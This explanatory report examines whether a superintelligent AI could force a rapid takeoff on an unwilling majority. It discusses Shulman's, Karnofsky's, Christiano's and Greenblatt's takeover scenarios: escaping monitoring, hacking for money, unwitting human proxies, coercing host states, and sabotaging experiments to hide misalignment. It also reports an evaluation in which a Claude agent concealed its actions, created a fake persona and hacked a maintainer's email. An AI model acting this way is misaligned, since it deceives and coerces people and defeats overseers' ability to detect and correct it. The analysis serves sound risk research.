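# Whether a superintelligent AI could force a rapid takeoff on an unwilling majority through human proxies, military force and economic coercion

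## The question and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers expect machines to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, a transition they call a takeoff. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy, persuasion and research. Most of the literature on takeoff is about how fast it might happen and whether humanity would survive it, but takeoff also raises a question about consent. Suppose most people want AI progress to go slowly. Could a superintelligence still bring about a rapid takeoff through human allies, armed force and economic pressure, and would it need to?

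The question came up early on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the first debate about AI risk. On March 13, 2012, a user called utilitymonster opened a thread there titled *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk*. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was warning that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe by default, and people complained that nobody had laid out the case clearly. The attempt by utilitymonster began with the premise that at some point the most powerful AI would go very swiftly from harmless to superintelligent. This AI would maximize some goal. Given the speed and the goal, it would hold a decisive advantage unless its makers used adequate controls, and the argument assumed they wouldn't. It would then ruin civilization shortly after the takeoff unless its makers had also given it goals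 that stably matched ours, which the first team to get there would fail to do.

One commenter added the condition "unless people want it to go slowly" to the first premise. The commenter argued that no law of nature requires development to be fast. A more unified society could probably progress as slowly as it wanted, and people had already proposed many ways to slow development. The commenter described insisting on a rapid takeoff as technological determinism that ignored sociology.

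That is a good objection, and nobody in the thread answered it. The replies instead attacked another remark in the same exchange, which dismissed rapid takeoff as a fundraising ploy. But a different participant had already proposed a shorter argument that begins to answer the objection. It borrows in part from the philosopher David Chalmers and concludes that superintelligence will arrive "before too long, absent defeaters". Chalmers counted disinclination, active prevention and disasters among the defeaters, so this more careful version already included the commenter's condition. It doesn't specify who has to be disinclined, though. The commenter pictured a unified society. If two thirds of a country want to go slowly and the rest don't, or if one country holds back while its rival builds, an AI that wants to speed up the takeoff could still work with those who are willing.

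A second user, XiXiDu, replied the same day with a long post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which doubted that an AI could get far without society's cooperation. XiXiDu argued that it takes a whole technological civilization to make a smartphone, and that if a hundred of today's best scientists and strategists went back to fight the Roman empire with machine guns, the Romans would adapt while the visitors ran out of ammunition. Money wouldn't solve the problem, in XiXiDu's view, because an AI couldn't use fake identities or a front man to build a new Intel or Apple within a few years without its creators noticing. XiXiDu also thought the AI couldn't hide its plans, since its creators could inspect its algorithms.

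The point about supply chains holds up better today than the point about inspection, because developers now train large neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and they can't determine a model's intentions just by reading its code. XiXiDu also doubted that a machine could make itself smart enough to prove something like Fermat's Last Theorem. That doubt is out of date, since AI had solved several well-known open problems in mathematics by late 2026. The best public models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research there, though none is yet a superintelligence in the sense above.

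### Software and industry

"Takeoff" covers both a software intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion, which a majority would experience very differently. A software intelligence explosion is fast progress that comes from AI improving its own algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of computers. It happens inside data centres, so people living nearby would not notice it. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of factories, robots and power supply once AI and robots can build more of themselves. It is much more visible because it requires land, grid connections, ore, machine tools and many permits.

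AI progress already comes from both better software and more hardware, according to figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold a year, without any new construction. Over the same period, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, which requires more chips and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth. But Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea of self-improving AI rapidly surpassing humans rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

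The distinction between software and industry matters here because a superintelligence can't force the takeoff that produced it. If one exists, the software part has already happened at least once, perhaps before most voters had heard of it. It could still force other parts, mainly the industrial explosion, but also any further software progress that its owners or a government wanted to pause. A weaker AI might try to force the software part, for example by keeping its developers from stopping a project, but it would have less power to do so.

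In this report, "majority wishes" means what most people in a country want, as shown by votes, polls or the decisions of elected institutions. These indicators can disagree. For example, voters may tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down and then elect a government that subsidizes data centres, and it isn't obvious that an AI which helps that government is overriding anyone. The definition also covers only one country at a time, and a majority that gets its way at home can still live through a takeoff that started abroad.

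### Coercion and its neighbours

Coercion means getting compliance by threatening or inflicting harm. It's easy to stretch the word to cover every kind of influence, so an example may help. An AI wants a huge power plant built, and a provincial governor must sign the permit.

- If the AI threatens to black out the province unless she signs, it is coercing her.
- If it shows her accurate figures on local jobs and she changes her mind, it has persuaded her.
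- If the figures come from a safety study that it forged, it has deceived her.
- If it puts money in her account, or in the provincial treasury, it has paid for the signature.
- If it accepts inspectors and a cap on the plant's size, and she signs in return, the two have bargained.

Economic pressure is hard to place on this list. Suppose the AI already runs the scheduling for the province's hospitals and tells the governor that it will stop unless she signs. Whether this is a threat of harm or a supplier declining to renew depends on what she was entitled to expect, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Much of the dispute over whether an AI could coerce a state economically is about cases like this one, where the harm is the loss of something the state has come to rely on.

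Hard power is the physical ability to defeat or deter those who resist. An AI can coerce people without it, for example through blackmail. It can also use the hard power of a human proxy, meaning a person, firm, faction or state that acts for an AI, knowingly or not. A general who moves troops on an AI's advice is a proxy even if he believes the advice came from his own staff, and so is a company that knows its client is an AI.

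It may also be hard to tell whether the general is using the AI or the AI is using him. If AI systems seize power from humans and keep it against their will, that is an AI takeover, most likely by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If the general seizes power with AI that obeys him, it is an AI-enabled coup. The two might look the same to citizens at first, and a majority that had wanted to go slowly would have lost either way. But the remedies differ, because a government can respond to a coup by arresting the general, which does little about an AI that can recruit another one.

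### How the idea developed

The 2012 thread used the phrase "decisive advantage" loosely. Two years later, in the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other assets big enough for complete world domination. The AI he describes gains this advantage through abilities far beyond human ones. It improves its own design, breaks into software, manipulates people, makes money for itself or for human allies, and invents weapons that overpower armies. It also plans well enough to avoid trying anything that humans could detect and stop.

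To force a takeoff, an AI would have to get its way with whoever controls the chips, electricity and permits. It might manage this even if it were far from able to rule the world, because it could still do enough damage for its threats to be taken seriously.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, weakens the assumptions in another way. Its argument relies on the number of AIs and does not require superintelligence. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Assuming that such an AI arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that this is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age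 population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

Humans could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe. In Karnofsky's account, human allies provide it by renting servers and buying property in their own names. This partly answers XiXiDu, because the AI doesn't have to secretly build a chipmaker like Intel if people have already built the chip plants and an ally can legally buy the output. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and honest promises of better treatment later as ways to win allies, of which only blackmail is coercion in the strict sense.

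Karnofsky openly stipulates that, "for some weird reason", the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another to do it. This is a fair way to isolate the question of ability, but his argument depends heavily on the coordination. Without it, the several hundred million copies would not act as one army. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs of their own, which would balance each other, and answers that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs are all on the same side.

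The philosopher Adam Bales starts where Karnofsky stops. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether humans must then lose theirs. Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and where it is illegitimate the other party loses. Power to do things can grow without anyone else losing, as when a researcher cures cancer and leaves everyone else better off. Bales shows that the argument that humans must lose power, because one party's power is another's weakness, confuses the two. AIs are usually expected to seek power because money, technology and the like are useful for almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, but it would take a separate argument to show that they would also want power over people.

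Bales gives two reasons an AI might want to control people. It could use their labour, and it could keep them from shutting it down or building a rival. But a weak AI can't control anyone, and a strong enough one has little to fear from people and little use for their work, which it can do better itself. Bales calls the range in between a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. In a forced takeoff, an AI that has just come out of a software explosion and has no factories or robots looks like a good candidate for this zone, because it needs human labour until the industrial explosion is well under way. After that, it would have much less reason to use human proxies.

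Even inside the zone, force may be a poor choice. People retaliate, and they would have other AI systems to help them, so Bales thinks an AI might do better to trade, as nations often do when they would lose more from war than they would gain. He also guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

Bales also separates three kinds of loss. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power, incapacitation is losing the means to build a decent daily life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilization goes. A takeoff that an AI forced on everyone could leave people rich and comfortable and still disenfranchise them. Majority wishes are a stricter test than the one Bales uses, because he counts even a lone dictator's whims as human influence. An AI-enabled coup that rushed the world into a takeoff would therefore disenfranchise nobody in his sense, however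 many people had voted against it.

### Four questions

The 2012 commenter's objection never got a reply. The objection and the possible replies to it raise four separate questions, and the main views on forced takeoff mostly answer different ones.

- Would an AI need to override a majority? Those who think coercion unnecessary say no. Firms and states compete, AI makes money, and people may carry out a handover, giving AI control of important systems by their own decisions, one contract at a time.
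- Could it override one? Those who think coercion would work say yes, and the researcher Carl Shulman has described scenarios in which it does. Those who expect armed forces to stop it say no.
- Would it gain by doing so? Those who expect trade say that it would usually get more, at less risk, by striking deals.
- Could people stop it in time? Here every view needs an answer, because a majority that can't act before the thing is finished might as well not exist.

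AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* illustrates the problem of reaction time with a car, which travels some distance before the driver reacts and more while the brakes work, so even perfect brakes can fail to prevent a crash. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a historical example. If the twentieth century had run at ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have taken 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Elections and legislatures would have to keep their ordinary calendars during such a speed-up.

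These views are partly compatible. Someone can believe that an AI could coerce a majority but would never need to, or that armies would defeat an open attack but would not stop an AI that works through signed contracts. The views conflict on narrower questions. One is how many people would knowingly help the AI, which both XiXiDu's objection and Karnofsky's reply depend on. Another is how much economic harm a state would bear before giving in.

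## The case that coercion through human allies would work

Carl Shulman gave one of the most detailed accounts of how an AI could override a majority in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how misaligned AI systems could concretely take over. In Shulman's account, people carry out much of the takeover. Forcing a takeoff requires less than taking over, so an AI that followed his steps would probably force one well before the last step.

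In Shulman's scenario, many AI systems are running, all of them would benefit from a takeover, and they coordinate, much as they do in Karnofsky's. They have also escaped the software that monitors and corrects them, and Shulman thinks this is the point where people may really lose, perhaps without noticing. The AIs could then wait while people built robots for them. But they might be in a hurry, because their developers will soon replace them with newer models or because someone may discover what they are doing. An AI that acts early has few machines of its own, so it depends on human help, willing or not.

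### From computing power to armed allies

The AI begins with enormous intelligence but almost no equipment, and its servers sit in large buildings that any air force could find and destroy. It therefore favours plans that require a lot of knowledge and few physical assets. Shulman compares this to improving software rather than hardware, because a better algorithm speeds up every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only chips not yet made.

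The AI would first need money, which it could steal by hacking. North Korea's government already does this around the world, with abilities that Shulman calls puny next to those of the United States or China, so a far better hacker should be able to raise a lot. Patel pointed out that someone has to walk into a bank and open the account, and Shulman conceded that nobody builds a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. But the AI could use the money to pay people for physical jobs, contacting them online under false pretences, so they would be human proxies without knowing it. XiXiDu had objected in 2012 that no front man could build a new Intel unnoticed, but in Shulman's scenario states would build the industry, not the hired people.

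Next, the AI acquires the means to cause mass death, which puts it in roughly the same position as a nuclear power. Governments that were ready to destroy its servers now have reason to hesitate. Shulman says this wouldn't be enough for a takeover, but it would deter many countermeasures. Patel asks whether governments would rather accept terrible losses than lose power to an AI altogether. Shulman thinks a leader would have to choose between certain disaster today and a promise of good treatment that might even be true, and that many would take the promise.

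This step looks weaker than Shulman makes it sound, because the threat is least believable early on, when the AI most needs it. An AI that moves early still needs people to run the power stations and build the robots, so carrying out its threat would ruin its own plans, and a government that understood this might refuse to give in. Shulman's partial answer is that the AIs may not care whether any particular copy survives, so retaliation would deter them less than it deters people. But they would still need a way to rebuild industry without human workers, and he admits that this would take either a very large installation or technology they have yet to develop.

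Once its servers are safer, the AI looks for a government to host it. If the United States and its allies lead in AI, it approaches countries that are behind. Shulman's examples are North Korea, Russia and China. The host supplies land, workers and materials for server farms and robot factories that the AI will control, and in return gets technology that lets it catch up. The two sides have little reason to trust each other, but the AI can start by handing over something whose value the host can check at once. Shulman thinks the knowledge on offer may be worth as much as the rest of the planet.

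Finally, the AI makes its allies hard to attack. Shulman recalls that when American forces fought Iraq's, the ratio of casualties was something like 100 to 1, and he attributes much of that to accurate weapons. Accuracy depends largely on processing information, so an AI could improve an ally's existing forces before any new factory opened. The more it improves each ally, the fewer allies it needs. Eventually, attacking the host would bring greater losses than any government will accept, and the host's industry keeps growing under that protection.

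By that stage the industrial explosion is already under way in one country. The AI need not threaten people in other countries, even though they may have voted to go slowly. Their own governments would see a neighbour's industry and army growing very fast and would come under heavy pressure to give up the slow policy. In the terms set out earlier, the AI has paid the host and coerced only those who wanted to bomb the servers, while everyone else has lost the option of going slowly in safety.

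### A portfolio, with politicians as the floor

When Patel suggested that superhuman chatbots could wreck a country's morale with propaganda, Shulman replied that "none of that is a magic weapon," because people resist persuasion a good deal. He thinks propaganda might tip a close contest, but he wants listeners to judge it together with the AI's other tools. Those tools make up for each other's gaps. Stolen money can pay people to run errands, even if it can't buy an army. Threats may keep others from bombing a factory that the AI had to build by other means. And a government that would otherwise dismiss an AI's offer may listen if refusing it is also dangerous.

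The AI's chances depend on whether it needs only one of its plans to work or all of them. If it has four independent ways to win an ally, each with a 30 percent chance of working, at least one succeeds about 76 percent of the time. But if it must succeed at five things in a row, each with an 80 percent chance, it gets through all five only about a third of the time. Shulman's scenario contains both patterns. The AI can try many governments and needs only one or two. But it also has to escape oversight, stay hidden or deter attack, find a host, and make sure that host survives until the factories run.

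He also asks how far the AI would get if it did only as well as effective human politicians, and he treats their record as a lower bound, which avoids guessing what superhuman persuasion would be like. The best human negotiators show what is possible, and an AI could add far more data about the other party, including secrets it had stolen. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced conservative and racist Southern politicians that he was the best hope for their cause. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected.

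Johnson's career shows that shrewd people can back someone who will betray them. But he had a Senate seat and decades to trade favours, and his patrons took him for one of their own. An AI that has just broken free of its developers has none of these advantages, and anyone who knows what it is will be on guard. Even if it is at least as skilled as the best politicians, it could still achieve less than they did.

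### Two states and one offer

Shulman's argument relies heavily on distrust between states. A lagging government may accept the AI's offer because it expects another government to accept, even if both would prefer that neither did. An example with invented numbers shows when this happens.

Two lagging states, Arden and Borea, each receive the offer. If both refuse, they stay behind the leading powers but keep the AI out of their territory, and each scores 6. If only one accepts, it gets new technology but hosts an AI it can't control, and scores 5, while the other faces a much stronger neighbour and scores 0. If both accept, neither gains on the other and the AI has two bases, so each scores 2. The table lists Arden's score first.

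| | Borea refuses | Borea accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden refuses** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Arden accepts** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Arden should refuse if it is sure that Borea will refuse, since it then gets 6 rather than 5, and accept if it is sure that Borea will accept, since it then gets 2 rather than 0. If it is unsure, let p be the probability it gives to Borea's accepting. Refusing is worth 6(1 − p) on average, and accepting is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, so accepting is better when p is above one third. If Arden sees a 40 percent chance that Borea will sign, it therefore signs a deal that it dislikes. Borea reasons the same way, so both sign and get 2, when they could both have refused and got 6.

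The AI can bring this about without making a better offer if it makes each government more suspicious of the other. For example, it could let Arden see a draft agreement with Borea, real or forged.

A credible promise can lower p. Suppose Arden and Borea promise each other to refuse, and each lets the other's inspectors visit every large new data centre. If p falls to 10 percent, refusing is worth 5.4 and accepting 4.7, so both refuse. Neither has to threaten the other, because each wants to refuse as long as the other does.

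A richer offer makes it harder for the two states to keep a promise to refuse. If a state that accepts alone scores 8 instead of 5, accepting beats refusing by 2 points whatever the other state does, so each gains by breaking its promise. Inspections then need to be backed by a penalty. If other countries impose an embargo that takes 3 points from any state that accepts, refusing beats accepting by 1 point in every case. Outsiders can spot large server farms, as Shulman notes, so they have a fair chance of catching a state that cheats. But they would have to act before the state hosting the AI becomes too dangerous to punish, and the AI will be working to shorten the time they have.

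The more states get the offer, the more likely it is that at least one accepts. If ten governments each have a 95 percent chance of refusing, and they decide independently, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one accepts. Shulman wants the major powers to give each other credible assurances that they won't race, before any AI can play them off against each other.

### Would any government be so foolish?

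Patel doubted that a government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a "faustian bargain". But he conceded that an AI might get around them by posing as a human group, such as a criminal gang looking for servers.

Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it never elected the officials whose rules it was supposed to obey, that it had nothing against humanity, and that treating people well afterwards would require little of it, which might be true. It could point out that somebody else would take the deal. It could also put personal pressure on leaders, who might care more about surviving the week than about their country's position in ten years.

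Patel and Shulman disagree about how leaders would score the options facing Arden and Borea. The fear of being left behind pushes a state to accept only because refusing alone scores 0 while accepting along with its neighbour scores 2. If leaders believe that hosting a misaligned AI is worse than being left behind, so that joint acceptance scores −1, each state refuses whatever it expects the other to do. Patel assumes that governments would see it this way. Shulman thinks many wouldn't, partly because the danger is uncertain and in the future while the rival is next door. On his account, governments have by this point already failed to stop an AI race that they all had reason to stop. That makes his reply fairly strong for regimes that are losing badly, but it is less convincing for a comfortable state that could wait for ordinary AI to get cheaper.

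Shulman's main historical evidence that people do accept such deals is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a comparison he credits to an OpenAI employee. Small bands of conquistadors had better weapons and could win local battles, but they would have perished facing a whole empire alone. Peoples who resented the Aztecs joined the Spaniards and made up the overwhelming majority of the army that brought the empire down. The Spaniards then gradually subjugated their allies as well. He thinks an AI could similarly get human factions to do much of the work of subjugating humanity while each looked after its own interests. Patel offers the East India Company as another case.

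Historians largely agree that local allies were important to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him first and then joined him. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The Tlaxcalans could easily have killed the rest. Aztec envoys urged them to change sides, and one of their commanders was in favour, but they stayed with Cortés. When he besieged the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local troops. In *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, Ross Hassig presents much of the war as a struggle among Mesoamerican peoples, who used the Spaniards for their own ends.

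Disease also contributed a lot to the Spanish victory. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan between the expulsion and the siege, and it killed many defenders along with Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had led the resistance. It also killed leaders among the Spaniards' allies, which gave Cortés a say in who replaced them. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall gives most weight to disease and to divisions among the native peoples. He ranks steel weapons next, especially the sword, and considers guns and horses too few to have decided much. Camilla Townsend, in *Fifth Sun* (2019), puts more emphasis on technology, including the ships that kept bringing men, horses and supplies.

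The comparison with Cortés is weak in several ways. Nobody planned the smallpox epidemic, so crediting the victory entirely to skill and alliances overstates what they can do. Cortés could draw on Spanish bases overseas that the Aztecs could not reach, whereas an AI's servers would be inside the countries it was trying to coerce. No other power in Mexico had steel, but governments facing a rogue AI would have some AI of their own unless, as Shulman assumes, all of it had been subverted. Modern leaders also know how Cortés's campaign ended. Finally, using Cortés as the example leaves out expeditions that failed, such as the one Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which only four of about 300 Spaniards survived.

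Still, the Tlaxcalans' choice was reasonable. They had a powerful enemy next door and a newcomer who could help against it, and they kept a good deal of self-government for much of the colonial period. Their decision in 1520 fits the example of Arden and Borea quite well. They backed a dangerous newcomer at his weakest moment because they feared their neighbour more. The conquest is therefore decent evidence that a badly threatened party will take such a deal, but much weaker evidence that the newcomer would win without an epidemic and a safe base.

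### Resistance afterwards

Patel's other objection was that weaker forces often beat stronger ones. The Taliban fought with decades-old rifles, and the Vietcong were poor and badly equipped, yet both outlasted the United States. Shulman answered that American technology was effective in both wars and could destroy any fixed position, but that the Americans couldn't stop local violence between people under the ethical, legal and reputational limits they worked within. He expects an AI to be overwhelmingly strong at stopping such violence, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones and would have no such limits. He concludes that insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover, and that people would have to prevent it much earlier.

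That reply works for the end of the story, when a government has already surrendered and the AI controls its territory. In the early steps, the fixed positions are the AI's own server farms, power lines and half-built factories. If modern forces can destroy any fixed position, they can destroy these, and saboteurs might destroy some of them too. Shulman accepts that the first phase is the most dangerous one for the AI, and gives this as a reason to expect the AI to stay secret as long as it can. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts several accounts, including Shulman's, because he thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than their proponents suggest.

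### Winning by moves nobody can predict

Some writers argue that the details of a scenario don't matter much. AISafety.info's introduction to AI risk compares a conflict with a superintelligence to a game of chess against Magnus Carlsen. You can be confident that he will win even though you can't predict his moves, since predicting them would require playing as well as he does. On this view, blocking the plan that Shulman describes achieves little, because a better strategist will find another.

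The same introduction adds that the argument only works if the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly good ones that haven't been found. In noughts and crosses, the world's best player can't beat a careful child, since both can see every move that matters. AISafety.info says the real world is complex enough, and lists earning money, persuading people, hacking and inventing technology among the available moves. That seems right as far as it goes, and Shulman's steps already combine several of these moves.

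Where the condition holds, the gap can open quickly. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem* that AI went from never beating even the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best in only a year. Anyone who had predicted its future play from its past games would have been badly wrong.

But both sides in Go start with equal resources and see the whole board, and a machine can practise by playing millions of games against itself. An AI that wanted to coerce a state would start with few resources and couldn't rehearse the war. Carlsen would lose to a decent club player if he had to start with only a king and a few pawns. Intelligence can make up for only part of such a shortage, so the argument from strategy depends on how much the AI already has.

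Patel put a version of the chess argument to Shulman, as something that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, might say. Shulman didn't want to rely on it. He said that good chess players build a strong position before they convert it into captures, and that one can describe how they do this without knowing the moves. He added that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to give rough examples of how it could happen. This is a better standard because it gives critics specific claims to attack. If every outline has a fatal gap, that should count against the conclusion, though less so when the opponent is supposed to be much smarter than the people who wrote the outlines.

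### Christiano's version in 2026

Paul Christiano thinks the systems Shulman spoke about in 2023, which seemed some way off then, may now be months away. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI serve human interests, and he used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In November 2026, shortly after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures in Toronto and a long interview.

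Christiano defines a takeover by who makes the decisions. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he means AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be about as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In that situation, a majority that wanted to slow down would have no say.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario from the interview. An AI company automates its own research, which sets off an intelligence explosion. A swarm of rogue agents inside the company gains effective control of it and copies itself to the outside. Billions of copies of superhumanly capable AI then take control of internet-based infrastructure and go on to overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the start to a far larger version of an earlier security incident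 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This version is faster than Shulman's and relies more on numbers and less on foreign governments. The AIs take over machines that people have already built and connected, so they have less need for a host that will build new ones. Its weak point is the last step, because Häggström's outline leaves out how control of the internet would become control of an army.

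Christiano says in his lectures that an AI could "recruit human allies or … play off humans with conflicting goals" (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He then describes a government that takes dramatic action to shut AI down. The AI spreads confusion, and a person on the street can't tell whether AI is causing the trouble or whether the government or a tech company is abusing AI. This adds to Shulman's argument the important point that an AI doesn't have to defeat or even frighten most people if it can keep them from agreeing on what is happening. Some of those who resist the shutdown may sincerely believe they are defending democracy against their own government.

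Christiano also describes a small example of this behaviour, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human who maintained the code got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user of the product to convince him that the request was reasonable. It also hacked his email. So an AI agent that wasn't superintelligent has already invented an ally to put social pressure on a person. However, it targeted only one maintainer and the ally was fake, and getting real people to take risks for an AI is much harder.

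Distrust between states also appears in Christiano's account, though there theft can replace the AI's offer. He thinks the leading labs are too poorly secured to keep a very powerful model, or the methods for building one, from leaking. According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks it would be especially dangerous if the United States concluded that further development was unsafe when an adversary already had the technology. American leaders would then have to choose between continuing with something they consider dangerous and stopping while the other country continues. They would be in Arden's position even though no AI had negotiated with anyone.

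In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the same year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In Toronto he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

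A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year and a takeover risk of around 10 percent imply that a superintelligence that arrived in that time would have about a 30 percent chance of taking over. This assumes that only a superintelligence could do it, and Christiano's figures are too rough for the result to be more than a guide. Shulman gave a similar estimate in 2023, putting the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, without a deadline. His estimate was no higher because he thought the AIs would have to carry out an "astonishingly difficult" conspiracy, in which they kept performing well in every test that humans could devise, including tests designed to expose them.

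Other forecasters disagree with Christiano mostly about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

These figures show that two researchers who have thought about the mechanics for years consider a forcible takeover a serious possibility, and that one of them thinks it could happen within a year. None of the figures measures the chance that an AI coerces a majority through human allies. The takeover estimates also cover scenarios in which the AI waits, deceives everyone or never needs an ally, and they would leave out those in which it forces a takeoff but stops short of a takeover.

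## The case that no coercion would be needed

Some people who take Shulman's scenario seriously think its threats and foreign hosts are mostly unnecessary. AI companies are already trying to build superintelligence, and governments want to get it before their rivals do. An AI that wanted a rapid takeoff might only have to do good work and keep quiet, even in a country where most people had said they wanted to go slowly.

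### Who takes the decisions

A takeoff starts with many small decisions, most of them routine for the people who make them, and never comes up for a single vote.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Executives of an AI company | A legislature, if it passes a law that makes such runs subject to approval |
| Using AI to do AI research | Managers and researchers inside the company | A legislature in principle, though outsiders can hardly see it happening |
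| Ordering chips | AI and cloud companies, which buy from a few chipmakers | National governments, mostly through export controls |
| Permitting a data centre | Local planning bodies, along with grid operators and utility regulators | Residents and the councils they elect, unless a higher level of government overrules them |
| Signing a military contract | Defence ministries | A legislature, through the budget |

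Voters come closest to a veto on data centres, which are large and usually need local approval. But a company that loses in one county can apply in the next, so opponents have to win nearly everywhere. Legislatures can refuse to fund a military AI system, though secrecy often limits how much their members know about it. Training and research are the hardest for voters to control, because they happen inside private firms. A majority therefore has more control over the industrial explosion than over the software explosion.

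AI research is already changing in this way. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 and was speeding up development of the next model. Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve this, and there was probably no single day when anyone inside decided it.

Customers have some influence, but it may shrink. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, roughly estimated that OpenAI used a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for big training runs. Once AI could automate the research, he thought a company might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training. That would leave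 almost nothing for customers, so a boycott would do the company little harm as long as investors kept funding it.

Competition helps explain why people who could refuse often agree. In his interview with Patel, Shulman imagined a fairly strict regime in which no American or allied company could go far beyond the size of earlier training runs without a government safety inspection. He thought officials might still settle for too little safety, because someone could always point to a rival about to overtake them. Companies within months of each other have a similar problem, because one that holds back gives up the profit and a competitor takes the risk anyway.

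### An AI that waits

Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible takeover story may be one he calls "humans give the AIs everything they need". It begins with an AI company that has automated nearly all its work. Its AIs are misaligned, and they write code so quickly that the staff no longer know exactly what is running. The AIs can use some of the company's computers for their own purposes, which Greenblatt calls a rogue deployment, and can train the next models to share their goals. They also sabotage the experiments that would expose them.

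Otherwise they do nothing aggressive. They cure diseases and help build up industry, and people are delighted that AI has turned out so well, apart from a few safety researchers who wonder whether the AIs' good behavior is fake. The AIs act against people only if people become an obstacle. By then the AIs may be running the armies and vast numbers of robots, and Greenblatt thinks they might not act until as late as the launch of space probes. They might never need to, in which case people could live happily on Earth without learning what the AIs were doing elsewhere.

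None of this would look like an attack to a majority that had wanted to go slowly. People would see new medicines and factories, and their governments would approve them one at a time. Many people might change their minds. The takeoff would then no longer go against the majority's wishes, although those wishes would be based on false test results.

Rival states play a larger part in Shulman's scenario of an AI that waits. As in his account of an early takeover, the AIs have escaped the software that monitors them, but here they keep quiet, and their developers continue to receive positive reports.

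Each major power fears that it would be helpless against a neighbour that had gone through an industrial explosion. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building robot armies that might one day overthrow it. As its lead shrinks, it authorises the automated industry and then the weapons, which the new factories can produce within months. The government discovers that it has lost control of its largely automated forces when they disobey an order.

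Greenblatt describes a similar scenario, which he calls a sudden robot coup. The United States and China each welcome their own robot army as protection against the other's, until the robots seize power. He points out that an off switch for such an army is hard to design. It has to respond to a remote signal, which an AI might block by shielding the robots, and it has to resist tampering by an AI that is very good at it.

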